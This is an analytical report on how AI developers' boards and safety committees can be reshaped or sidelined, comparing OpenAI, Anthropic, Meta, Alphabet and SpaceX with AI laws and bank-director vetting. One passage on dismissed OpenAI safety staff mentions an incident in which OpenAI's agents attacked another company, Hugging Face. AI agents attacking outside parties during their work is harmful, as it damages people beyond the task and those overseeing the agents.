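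Under paragraph 10, the chair must be a director of the Foundation and not of the company. The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the board's regular information and any other information it gets about safety. The paragraph names Kolter as chair only at the time of the restructuring, so the Foundation's board can replace him. Christiano is the only other current director who qualifies. To choose anyone else, the Foundation's board would have to recruit a new director or move one off the company's board.

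Paragraph 11 preserves the committee's power to halt a release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. It also requires advance notice to the attorney general of "any material changes to the SSC's authority". A separate list of changes requires 21 days' notice, but paragraph 11 does not specify how far in advance notice must be given, so a day might be enough.

The four paragraphs do not govern changes to members other than the chair. The committee has no minimum size, fixed terms or required expertise, and its members do not have to be independent of management. A separate paragraph requires the audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance committees of the company's board to consist solely of independent directors, but it does not cover the SSC. The memorandum therefore does not bar Altman from rejoining the SSC.

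The Foundation could put all eleven of its directors on the committee. The nine who also run the company could then outvote Kolter and Christiano. The committee would keep the same formal authority and chair, so OpenAI would have a strong argument that it did not have to notify California.

The attorney general could reply that a committee packed with company directors no longer gives the Foundation an "effective" approval right consistent with past practice. This is plausible, but the phrase seems to describe the committee's power over the company, not its membership. A better reply is that packing the committee to bring forward a profitable release would breach the directors' duty under paragraph 5 to act in support of the mission. That motive would be difficult to prove, especially if the minutes refer to broader expertise.

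Delaware's conditions do not clearly limit the other members either. The summary from the Delaware Department of Justice mentions no such limits, and one new committee member probably would not be a significant enough change to require notice.

### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

At the time of Anthropic's October 2026 filing, its board's safety and risk committee had two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Neither is an Anthropic executive.

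Under Delaware's default rules, Anthropic's full board can replace members of the safety committee by majority vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's four directors could therefore decide the committee's membership if all four agreed, but if two of them missed a meeting, the other three directors could outvote the remaining two.

The Trust elects directors but not committee members. It can remove someone from the committee only by dismissing them from the board, and only if it elected them. The board would then fill the committee seat. The Trust appointed Narasimhan, so it can remove him this way. If shareholders elected Liddell, as Ewan Kingston's revised count suggests, the founders could normally remove him with their 50.1% of the votes.

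By default, a two-member committee needs both members present to hold a valid meeting and both votes to decide anything. If the members disagree, the company can't release a model under a policy that requires the committee's approval, but it can under a policy that requires a committee vote to stop the release. The board could end the deadlock by appointing a third member.

Management may also have some influence over the choice of members. At many companies, the nominating and governance committee recommends directors for the other committees. According to Anthropic's prospectus, Daniela Amodei chairs the company's board and sits on its nominating and governance committee.

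Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Two outside directors might well pause a release in a good quarter, but after a bad one they would also have to consider whether their colleagues would let them stay on the committee.

### Google's council and Meta's Oversight Board

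Members of a safety body outside the board are not necessarily harder to remove. On 26 March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who would advise it on AI ethics. One of them was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal because of her views on transgender people and immigration, and another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

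Google had chosen all the members and could end the council on its own. It had little to lose by doing so, because the council could only give advice. The episode also complicates the case for giving staff or the public more influence over appointments, because outside pressure ended the council instead of improving it.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave much stronger protection to its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta put an initial $130 million into a separate trust to fund the Board. The company chose the first four co-chairs and worked with them to select the other early members. Since then, a committee of the Board has proposed new members and the trustees have appointed them.

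Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, with a limit of three. The trustees can dismiss a member for breaching the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content. Meta, a majority of the individual trustees and a majority of the Board must all agree to change the Board's charter. Meta therefore cannot replace the members who made a ruling in order to get a different one, whereas OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's board could try to do this with their committees.

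The Board's weakness is its limited remit. Meta must follow its rulings on particular posts but not its policy recommendations. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, without removing any of the Board's members. The Board later criticised Meta for acting hastily and outside its regular procedure. Meta also decides how much money to give the trust once the existing funds run low.

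A safety committee cannot copy this model completely. A Delaware committee that exercises the board's own powers must consist of directors, who owe duties to the company. An outside body would need a consent right in the charter or a contract. But a developer could easily adopt Meta's rule against dismissing members for their decisions.

### Weakening a committee without removing anyone

In the earlier example, directors D and E used their two votes on the three-member safety committee to block a model that the third member, C, and the executives A and B wanted to release. Suppose the Council can now veto the appointment or removal of any director and any change in the number of board seats. A, B and C can no longer bring in F and G to outvote D and E, but they still have at least four other options.

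A, B and C could add members to the committee. Its terms exclude executives, but the three have a majority on the board and can delete that rule. They could then appoint A and B to the committee, which would approve the release by three votes to two. The Council would have no say because A and B are already directors. A rule on appointments would prevent this only if it covered appointments to the committee as well as to the board.

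Extending the Council's veto to committee appointments would not stop the directors from shortening members' terms. Suppose D and E joined the committee two years ago and C joined last month, all for three-year terms. The board then cuts the term to one year, with immediate effect. The terms of D and E have now expired, leaving C as the only member. Nobody has joined the committee, so the Council has nothing to approve, and the directors would say that they had not removed anyone. A new term limit had a similar effect on Ben & Jerry's independent board when the ice-cream maker's parent company made long-serving members ineligible.

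The majority could also leave all three members in place and narrow the committee's mandate. The company's policy requires the committee's approval for every "new model". A, B and C could redefine that as a model trained from scratch, so that the company could release its latest system without approval as an update to an old one. Or they could reverse the procedure, so that a release goes ahead unless the committee votes unanimously to stop it. D and E would still have two of the three votes, but C alone could prevent them from stopping a release. A rule on appointments would not cover either change, however broadly it defined an appointment.

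At OpenAI, paragraph 11 of the California Attorney General's memorandum should at least lead to notice of a change like this. But the Foundation would be the first to judge whether the change was "material", and redefining one technical term might not look like a change in authority.

Finally, the executives could **restrict the committee's information**. They could send it the safety test results the evening before a decision, replace the full results with a two-page summary, or move the staff who normally brief it to other work. This may not need a board vote, so no outside approver would find out unless someone complained. It is probably the hardest method to prevent, because a committee cannot easily tell what it has not received.

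OpenAI's committee chair has some protection against this, since paragraph 10 entitles him to whatever the company's board receives about safety. But it gives him no right to a worrying result that executives keep from the board. The paragraph does not extend the right to the board's safety information to the other committee members, although those who sit on the board receive it anyway.

A committee of part-time directors depends heavily on other people to find problems. Not For Private Gain argued that such directors could not realistically oversee a company with thousands of employees without full-time staff and expert consultants. It also called on the attorneys general to require the committee to record its reasoning in writing when it made each important decision. The record would help outsiders see whether the committee had received enough information to decide.

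Two disputes in 2026 concerned the people who supply this kind of information at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that in July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Even if the team was disbanded, the company may have moved its work elsewhere, so the report is weak evidence that the committee learned less.

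In the other dispute, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote directly to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies after the company dismissed all three from safety and alignment jobs. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts as they had before. This is the account of people who had just lost their jobs, and OpenAI may have had good reasons that it could not discuss. But two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, so they had the kind of knowledge the committee needs.

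If they are right about the effect on their colleagues, the committee could lose some of its best sources while keeping every member and every formal power. A veto over appointments would not help. The committee would need its own right to question staff and obtain test results, and employees would need protection for answering.

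## What is shareholder approval worth when one person holds most of the votes?

Shareholder approval is worth very little when one person holds most of the votes, because that person can give it alone. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, as does Elon Musk at SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026. At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority. A rule that shareholders must approve new directors would restrain these founders only if it excluded their votes.

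### How 15% of the shares can carry most of the votes

If every share carries one vote, investors' power over a company matches the money they have at risk. A multi-class structure breaks this link by giving some shares more votes than others. Typically the founder keeps Class B shares with ten votes each, and the public buys Class A shares with one.

Suppose an AI developer has 1,000 shares. The founder owns 150 Class B shares, which is 15% of the equity, and other investors own 850 Class A shares. The founder has 1,500 votes out of 2,350, or about 64%. More generally, a founder who owns a fraction *e* of the equity, in shares with *k* votes each, has this fraction of the votes:

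*ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*)

A person whose shares carry ten votes each, when all other shares carry one, needs just over 9% of the equity (more than 1/11) to hold a majority of the votes.

Raising money by selling shares normally reduces such a majority. If the company sold another 1,000 Class A shares, the founder would have 1,500 of 3,350 votes, or about 45%. If it instead issued 1,000 non-voting shares, the founder would still have 64% of the votes, with only 7.5% of the equity.

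Suppose the company's charter requires shareholders to approve any new board seat. The founder has enough votes to approve one even if every other shareholder opposes it.

### Who holds the votes at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Zuckerberg has 61% of Meta's votes with roughly 13% of its stock, according to a shareholder proposal in *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* from PRI, a network of investors. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists twelve directors for election to one-year terms. The board can also add directors between shareholder meetings. In January 2025 it announced three, including Dana White, head of the Ultimate Fighting Championship, and shareholders first voted on them that May.

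No outsider has to approve a new Meta director, and Meta's Oversight Board has no role in the choice. The one partial exception to Zuckerberg's freedom has been a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. It required a privacy committee of independent directors nominated by an independent committee. Only a supermajority could remove them, a rule meant to prevent Zuckerberg from doing so with his simple majority alone.

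Alphabet's Class B shares have ten votes each, its Class A shares have one and its Class C shares have none. The founders, Page and Brin, hold 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a financial data seller's analysis of the company's filings. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, so these awards never reduce the founders' voting power. Alphabet (2026) asked its Class A and Class B holders to vote on ten directors in June. It has long told investors that its board, not its shareholders, fills vacancies and new seats.

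SpaceX gives its founder the most protection. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) projects that Musk will hold about 82% of the votes after the June listing. Based on the filing's share counts, he would own about 46% of the equity. Class B shares, nearly all of them his, also elect 51% of the authorised directors, rounded up. That is five on a board of nine and eight on a board of fifteen, so nobody can dilute his majority by adding seats. The same drafting would stop a board from diluting a safety trust's directors by enlarging itself.

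Only Class B holders or the directors they elected can fill an empty or new Class B seat. The remaining directors can fill the other seats, as can all shareholders in a vote that Musk also controls. Only Class B holders can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called this "not common", since boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive (Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*).

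Class B holders can elect 51% of the board as long as any Class B share exists. If Musk sold nine-tenths of his Class B shares, which would turn into Class A shares on sale, and the other Class B holders kept theirs, he would still have a majority of Class B. He could therefore choose most of the directors, although his remaining Class B shares would make up only about 4% of the company's stock.

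| Company | Who elects directors | Who fills new seats | Outside approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | All voting shareholders; Zuckerberg has 61% of votes | Usually the board | None |
| Alphabet | All voting shareholders; Page and Brin have 52.7% | The board | None |
| SpaceX | Class B elects 51% of seats, all voting shareholders the rest; Musk controls both votes | For Class B seats, Class B holders or their directors; for other seats, all voting shareholders or the remaining directors | None |

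### SpaceX's move to Texas and xAI's lost status

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, so the Delaware cases on boards that enlarge themselves for improper reasons do not bind the Texas courts. The company's bylaws also make it hard to bring such a case. A shareholder suing on the company's behalf needs 3% of its shares, worth roughly $53 billion at the listing price of $135. Most disputes must go to the Texas Business Court or, failing that, to arbitration, and shareholders cannot bring class actions unless the company agrees. Under Texas law, they would also have to prove that a director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law.

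Shareholders who want to put a proposal to a vote must ask holders of at least 67% of the votes for support. Everyone except Musk holds about 18% combined, so nobody can make a proposal without asking him. Director nominations are exempt from this rule, but Musk has enough votes to defeat any nominee.

xAI once had a public purpose in its own founding documents. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024. Losing the status did not change who controlled the board, but it did remove the directors' legal duty to consider the public, and those who owned the company could make that choice without asking a regulator. xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025 and joined SpaceX eleven months later. SpaceX's accounts treat both deals as transactions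 between companies under common control.

### DeepMind's attempt to get an independent board

DeepMind's founders tried to limit its owner's control over the company. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never published the members' names. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks that spring.

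According to the Journal, the founders had considered a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. In *Supremacy*, a 2024 book on DeepMind and OpenAI, the journalist Parmy Olson describes a plan for a "global interest company" with independent directors on its board. Neither Google nor DeepMind has published the draft terms, and these accounts rely heavily on unnamed insiders. They are weak evidence on the most important details, such as who could replace the independent directors and whether those directors could have stopped a release.

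When the talks ended, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work. Google owned DeepMind outright and paid for its research, so it had little reason to concede more. The founders had their best chance to demand an independent board before they sold the company.

A rule about Alphabet's directors would not have protected its subsidiaries' boards, because a parent company can replace a subsidiary's directors without changing its own. The same is true of xAI now that it is part of SpaceX. An approval rule would have to specify which company's board it covers, and it should probably cover both the parent's and the subsidiary's.

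### What an ordinary shareholder vote would change

At Meta, a rule requiring shareholder approval would make the company announce a new director in advance and explain the choice. Zuckerberg could then approve the appointment. At SpaceX, Musk could approve a change the same day by written consent.

The rule could even give the founder more power. Suppose Meta's independent directors wanted to create a seat for an AI safety researcher whom Zuckerberg disliked. Today they could try to do this by a board vote, though he could remove the researcher later. If shareholders had to approve the appointment first, he could block it without publicly removing anyone.

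Musk is the only person who has to agree at SpaceX, whereas neither of Alphabet's founders has a majority alone. If Page and Brin disagreed about a director, the other shareholders would decide. Control through Anthropic's Class F stock likewise depends on agreement among the company's founders.

A rule limited to directors would also leave out changes to board committees. Meta restructured its board committees in 2025, creating one for audit and privacy and another for risk and strategy. Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee that October. A founder who controls the board can have it reverse such changes.

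### A vote that leaves the founder out

A better rule would count only the votes of shareholders with no ties to the founder. Company law already uses such votes for some conflicts of interest. Under Section 21.606 of the Texas business code, certain mergers with a large shareholder need approval from two-thirds of the shares not owned by that shareholder or their associates, unless the board gave its approval early enough. The section does not cover board appointments.

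When one shareholder controls at least 30% of a company's votes, London's listing rules require an independent director to win both a majority of all votes and a majority of the independent shareholders' votes. If the independent shareholders refuse, the company can hold a second vote about three months later that requires only a majority of all votes, so they can delay an appointment but have no lasting veto.

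Official results can hide how the unconnected shareholders voted. In the invented company, where the founder has 1,500 of the 2,350 votes, a director could win with 80% support even if most of the unconnected shareholders' votes were against. That 80% would be 1,880 votes, made up of the founder's 1,500 and only 380 of the other 850.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates the outside vote by assuming that all Class B shares supported the board. On that basis, no director lost the outside vote in 2026, although John Hennessy, the board's chair, received only 53.8% of it, compared with 85% officially. If Class B made up about the same share of the votes cast in 2025, any director with official support below about 84% lost the outside vote that year. That would include Hennessy, with 83.4%, and Page, with 80.9%. These estimates are rough, and Hennessy's 2025 result is so close to the threshold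 that a few Class B votes against him would mean he had won the outside vote.

Neither man faced any consequences. Alphabet nominated the same ten people in 2026 and all of them won. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a director who fails to win a majority should offer to resign, but the count includes Class B votes. The governance committee, which Hennessy chairs, would consider the resignation.

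Meta does not publish voting results by share class either. In 2019, shareholder campaigners estimated that about 68% of its outside votes supported replacing Zuckerberg, who still chairs the board, with an independent chair. Illinois state treasurer Frerichs (2026) urged shareholders to vote for a proposal that would make Meta publish these results. Meta replied that it was already transparent about its share structure and that the extra figures would not benefit shareholders. Without those figures, outsiders can only estimate how often a majority of unconnected shareholders has opposed a Meta director.

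A majority of votes cast would be a more practical threshold for such a vote than the Texas standard of two-thirds of all unconnected shares. If Alphabet adopted the Texas standard, every share not voted would count as a refusal. Only about 69% of Class A votes were cast for, against or in abstention on directors in 2026, so even R. Martin Chávez, who won an estimated 96.7% of those votes, would have been right at the two-thirds threshold.

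The company would also have to decide which shareholders count as unconnected. Funds linked to Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, hold about 500 million Class A shares, nearly 8% of those Musk does not own. Counting them as unconnected would make it easier for Musk to win the vote, but a company could also use a vague definition to exclude its critics.

Unconnected shareholders are independent of the founder but may not care about AI safety. In 2026 a pension plan of the United Church of Canada asked Alphabet to add AI oversight to its audit committee's charter. Only an estimated 11.5% of outside votes were for this proposal, while 95.9% were for giving every share an equal vote. Some investors may have thought the new risk committee was enough, although it met only once in 2025. Still, these shareholders seem much more likely to defend their own voting rights than to defend a director who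 wants to delay a model.

### The case for founder control

Meta's board defends its share structure by arguing that it lets directors and managers focus on the long term. This could matter for safety, because Zuckerberg or Musk could delay a profitable model for a year and accept a fall in the share price without fear of dismissal, while an ordinary chief executive might lose the job. Even the Council of Institutional Investors, which criticises SpaceX's structure in its letter *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), accepts that founder-led companies can create substantial value.

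But the same freedom lets a founder take risks that investors would refuse. Alphabet's capital spending rose from $32.3 billion in 2023 to $91.4 billion in 2025, and shareholders who thought this reckless could not have replaced the board. Shareholders also cannot force a founder to listen to warnings. Reuters reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting the shareholders who raised them at annual meetings. At a company without a controlling shareholder, the board might have ignored them too, but they would have had a chance of replacing it.

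The critics' main objection is that SpaceX's other shareholders would carry most of the economic risk with almost no say. Fortune (2026) described a letter in which overseers of public funds made this complaint. This is a good argument for investors' rights, but a weaker one for protecting people outside the company, who would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model and have no shares to vote.

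The Council of Institutional Investors would prefer one vote per share from the start. Failing that, it wants extra votes to expire within seven years of a listing unless each class of shareholders agrees to extend them. A proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* suggested a similar period for Meta. SpaceX set no expiry date. Even if it had accepted the seven-year limit, Musk could have kept control until 2033, and the limit would not have affected the models xAI released before then.

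## Do regulators approve directors, in AI or in other industries?

Regulators approve directors in banking and in parts of the defence industry, but none of the main AI rules in the United States or the European Union gives a regulator that power. Most of these rules make developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Some also call for an outside audit or a board safety committee, but the company chooses the committee's members.

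### What AI rules ask of boards

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that make the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write, implement and publish a safety framework (legislative digest in CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*). The framework must document the company's governance structures (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). The law does not prescribe those structures, so a developer with no safety committee can comply by describing the structures it does have.

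A published framework could still make some board changes more visible. DLA Piper (2025) explains that a developer has 30 days to publish any "material modification" and the reasons for it, and that the law does not define the term. In the earlier example, directors A, B and C enlarged the safety committee to get a model released. If the framework required only that a board committee approve releases, they would have nothing to publish. If it specified the committee's size, they would have to publish the change, but could do so four weeks after releasing the model.

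Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the California regime "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk. Disclosure is not an adequate check on board changes, because the public learns of them too late to object.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but also requires large developers to register with the state every two years. It assigns their oversight to the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. In 2024 the department told banks how it expected them to vet the character and fitness of their directors. Its staff therefore know about vetting directors, but the Act gives them no say over who directs an AI company.

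Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, adds audits that begin in 2028. In most other respects it follows the California and New York laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws now amount to a national standard, because developers will operate in all three states.

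The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, requires the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects auditors to check whether those people have enough authority and resources, and suggests board or committee oversight as one possible control. An auditor could therefore criticise a company that had weakened its safety committee. But the company chooses the auditor, the audit is annual, and a critical report does not reverse a board vote. The largest fine, for a repeat violation, is $3 million, which is at most 0.6% of a covered developer's yearly revenue.

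The Illinois bill also requires developers to tell the state who owns them. A private company must name every owner with at least 5%, but a publicly traded company must name only those with at least 50%. Elon Musk controls SpaceX with less than half of its equity, so the company might not have to name him if the state counts equity instead of votes. The bill does not require developers to name their directors, although the state agency can ask for more information.

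One Illinois provision would make it harder for executives to control what a safety committee hears. Large developers must let safety staff report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. A director accused in a report does not receive it.

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced another California bill, SB 813, in 2025. As introduced, it would have the state attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers' safety practices, and would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. The state would vet the certifiers but not the developers' directors. A certifier could perhaps require an independent safety committee, but no developer would have to seek certification.

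The European Union is more specific about who should be responsible. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company must make a body such as a board committee or an independent council responsible for overseeing these risks. It must also say who manages the risks day to day, who monitors that work and who checks it internally. The company sends its safety and security framework, and later updates, to the EU's AI Office.

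Most leading developers signed the code, but xAI accepted only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. Neither the AI Office nor the European Commission can reject a director, though the Office can question a company about how it has allocated these responsibilities, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine companies that breach the Act's rules on these models.

### The White House accord

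In September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* commits each company to controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator, and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

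This is the only American measure here that explicitly calls for a board committee. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have agreed to hire an auditor by the end of December 2026 and "aim to have" the committee meet by 31 January 2027.

But the quoted text does not define "independent" or restrict changes to the committee's membership. F and G, the directors whom A, B and C brought in to outvote their colleagues, are not executives, so a committee that included them could still satisfy the accord. It is also unclear whether OpenAI could satisfy it with its Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the nonprofit's board, not the company's.

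The companies are also free to choose their auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government will not appoint one or set a single method of testing. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that this avoids the usual problems of government licensing, and adds that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might punish a company that breaks a public promise. This is only a possibility, because the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism of its own (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The FTC might have a case against a company that never set up its committee, but its case would be much weaker against one that did so and later replaced the members.

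| Rule | Disclosure | Outside audit | Named oversight body | Approval of directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Public framework | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Public framework, registration | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Public framework, owners | Yearly from 2028 | No | No |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Through certification | Voluntary certification | No | No |
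| EU code of practice | Framework sent to the AI Office | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | Board committee or other suitable body | No |
| White House accord | Not specified | Yes, by a firm the company chooses | Independent board committee | No |

### How Britain and the euro area vet bank directors

A bank's shareholders can replace a bad board, but depositors and taxpayers, who may also lose money when the bank fails, have no vote on its directors. The same argument applies to outsiders whom a dangerous AI model could harm.

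Under section 59 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a bank must take reasonable care to ensure that nobody takes on a senior management role without a regulator's approval. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, handles approvals for most of these roles and needs the agreement of the Financial Conduct Authority. These roles include the chief executive, the chair of the board, and the chairs of the risk, audit and pay committees.

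An outside director with no such role does not need advance approval. Instead, the bank assesses the director and notifies the regulators. Britain therefore controls who chairs a bank's risk committee more tightly than who else sits on it. OpenAI's agreement with California has a similar gap.

The bank has to investigate a candidate before it applies for approval. It checks criminal records, asks for references covering six years, and writes a statement of the person's responsibilities. The regulators then consider the candidate's honesty and reputation, competence, and financial soundness, and sometimes interview the candidate. They can approve the candidate, refuse, or approve with conditions or for a limited time.

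The statute gives the regulators three months to decide on an application, not counting time spent waiting for missing information. In 2025 the government said it would cut the limit to two months, and the regulators began working to that target. If they propose to refuse, they must give reasons, and the bank and the candidate can respond and then appeal to a tribunal. When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, someone else can usually cover the post for up to twelve weeks without approval.

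In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) has assessed the directors of the largest banks since November 2014. Its remit is wider than the British one because it covers ordinary outside directors too. The ECB looks at experience, reputation, conflicts of interest, available time, and whether the board as a whole has the knowledge it needs. A reputable candidate can therefore fail if the board already has enough lawyers but nobody who understands computer systems.

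EU law also limits how many boards a director of a significant bank can sit on. The usual maximum is either one executive post and two outside directorships, or four outside directorships. Seats within one corporate group generally count as one. Under such a limit, Robin Vince, who heads BNY and sits on OpenAI's boards, could hold at most one other outside directorship at a commercial company.

The timing of approval has varied between countries. In some, the ECB assessed directors only after they had started work, so a refusal meant removing a sitting director. An EU directive adopted in 2024 moves towards earlier checks by generally requiring large banks to apply at least 30 working days before a new executive director or board chair takes office.

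The ECB has typically assessed between two and three thousand appointments a year and has formally refused very few, but a bank that learns of serious doubts about its candidate usually withdraws them to spare both a public refusal. Banks also decide not to propose some people because they expect them to fail. The number of refusals therefore understates the effect of vetting, while the number of withdrawals may overstate it, since some candidates withdraw because they have taken another job.

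### The American rule for troubled banks

US regulators do not normally vet the directors of an established, healthy bank in advance. Under section 1831i of title 12 of the US Code, a bank that is short of capital or in a "troubled condition" must give its federal regulator at least 30 days' notice of a new director or senior executive. The regulator can disapprove the choice within 90 days, but only if it finds that the person's competence, experience, character or integrity makes the appointment contrary to the interests of depositors or the public.

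Under the American rule, a new director can take office if the regulator does nothing, whereas a British candidate has to wait for approval. To block the appointment, the American regulator has to object and justify its objection. The rule also covers few banks. In 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation counted about 60 problem banks out of roughly 4,400.

The regulations make an exception when shareholders elect someone whom management did not propose. That director can start immediately, and the bank must notify the regulator within two business days. The regulator can still object, but the old board cannot use the waiting period to keep the new director out. A similar exception would matter at an AI developer whose shareholders wanted to replace a reckless board.

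American regulators can also remove bank directors for serious misconduct and ban them from the industry. Proving misconduct takes longer than refusing a candidate, so a director may do damage before regulators can remove them.

### Banks that failed under approved directors

HBOS, a large British bank, needed a government-backed rescue by its rival Lloyds in 2008 after years of reckless lending. Britain already had a system for approving directors, and its regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had approved the people who ran HBOS. James Crosby, HBOS's chief executive until 2006, joined the FSA's board and later became its deputy chair. By the time a parliamentary commission reported on the collapse in 2013, the FSA had punished only one HBOS executive, Peter Cummings, whom it fined £500,000 and banned.

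In another case, in 2010, the FSA approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chair of the Co-operative Bank, on the understanding that the bank would appoint two deputy chairs who knew more about finance. Three years later the regulator found that the bank was £1.5 billion short of capital. Flowers told a parliamentary committee that the bank had about £3 billion of assets, when it had about £47 billion.

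The FSA had noticed the weakness and accepted a compromise. An AI regulator would be similarly tempted to approve a well-connected candidate who knew little about the technology, especially if the company promised that other directors would provide the missing expertise.

Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, American regulators had found problems with its management but had not classed it as troubled, so it could appoint directors without giving notice under section 1831i. It also had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. A rule that applies only after a regulator has recognised serious trouble would suit AI developers poorly, because their first sign of trouble could be a harmful release.

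In 2016, after the financial crisis, Britain replaced its old system for bankers with one that gives each senior manager a written list of responsibilities. Approval at appointment cannot guarantee good conduct for years afterwards, so regulators can also punish a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

### Does vetting make boards better?

There is little good evidence on the effects of vetting bank directors. Regulators usually introduce vetting for all of a country's banks at once, so researchers cannot compare those banks with similar ones that have no vetting. They also cannot observe how refused candidates would have performed.

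The PRA evaluated Britain's newer system in 2020 and reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed saw a positive effect on behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator. The system also combined approval with personal responsibility, and the survey could not separate their effects.

Other studies test whether better-qualified directors run safer banks, as competence checks assume. Harald Hau and Marcel Thum (2009) collected biographical details on 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. Banks whose board members had less financial knowledge and experience tended to lose more in the crisis. State-owned banks had the least qualified boards and differed from private banks in other ways, so with only 29 banks the study cannot show that weak boards caused the losses. Germany gave its regulator real power over these board members in 2009, after most of the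 damage had happened.

Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson (2014) found nearly the opposite in the United States, where banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and performed worse during it. Expert directors may have understood complicated investments well enough to approve them, and shareholders stood to gain if the risks paid off.

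The two studies are compatible if expertise makes directors more effective at pursuing whatever aim they already have. Expertise helps directors judge safety evidence, but it does not make them cautious, so an AI regulator could approve a board of excellent machine learning researchers and find that they released models faster.

Powerful regulators can also do harm. Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine (2006) used surveys of more than 2,500 firms in 37 countries to compare styles of bank supervision. Where regulators had more power to intervene in banks, firms were if anything more likely to say that corrupt bank officials made it hard to get loans. Rules that made banks disclose more to private investors had better results. The measure of power combined many things, including the ability to replace directors. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about approving new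 directors, but it counts against assuming that a regulator will use such a power well.

### Directors the Pentagon approves

The US Defense Department vets some directors for a narrower purpose. A company that works with classified information needs a security clearance. If it has a foreign owner, the government must be satisfied that the owner cannot access that information or disrupt the work. Section 117.11 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out several arrangements for preventing this, and the stricter ones give the government a say in who sits on the board.

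Under a special security agreement, a foreign parent that controls an American company can have representatives on the company's board, but outside directors must outnumber them. The government must approve the outside directors, who must be American citizens living in the United States, hold security clearances, and have no earlier ties to the company or its parent. BAE Systems, Inc., the American arm of the British defence company, operates under such an agreement.

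The parent cannot regain the advantage by enlarging the board. If it adds a third representative, it needs a fourth outside director, whom the government must also approve. This has much the same effect as guaranteeing a trust a majority of the authorised seats.

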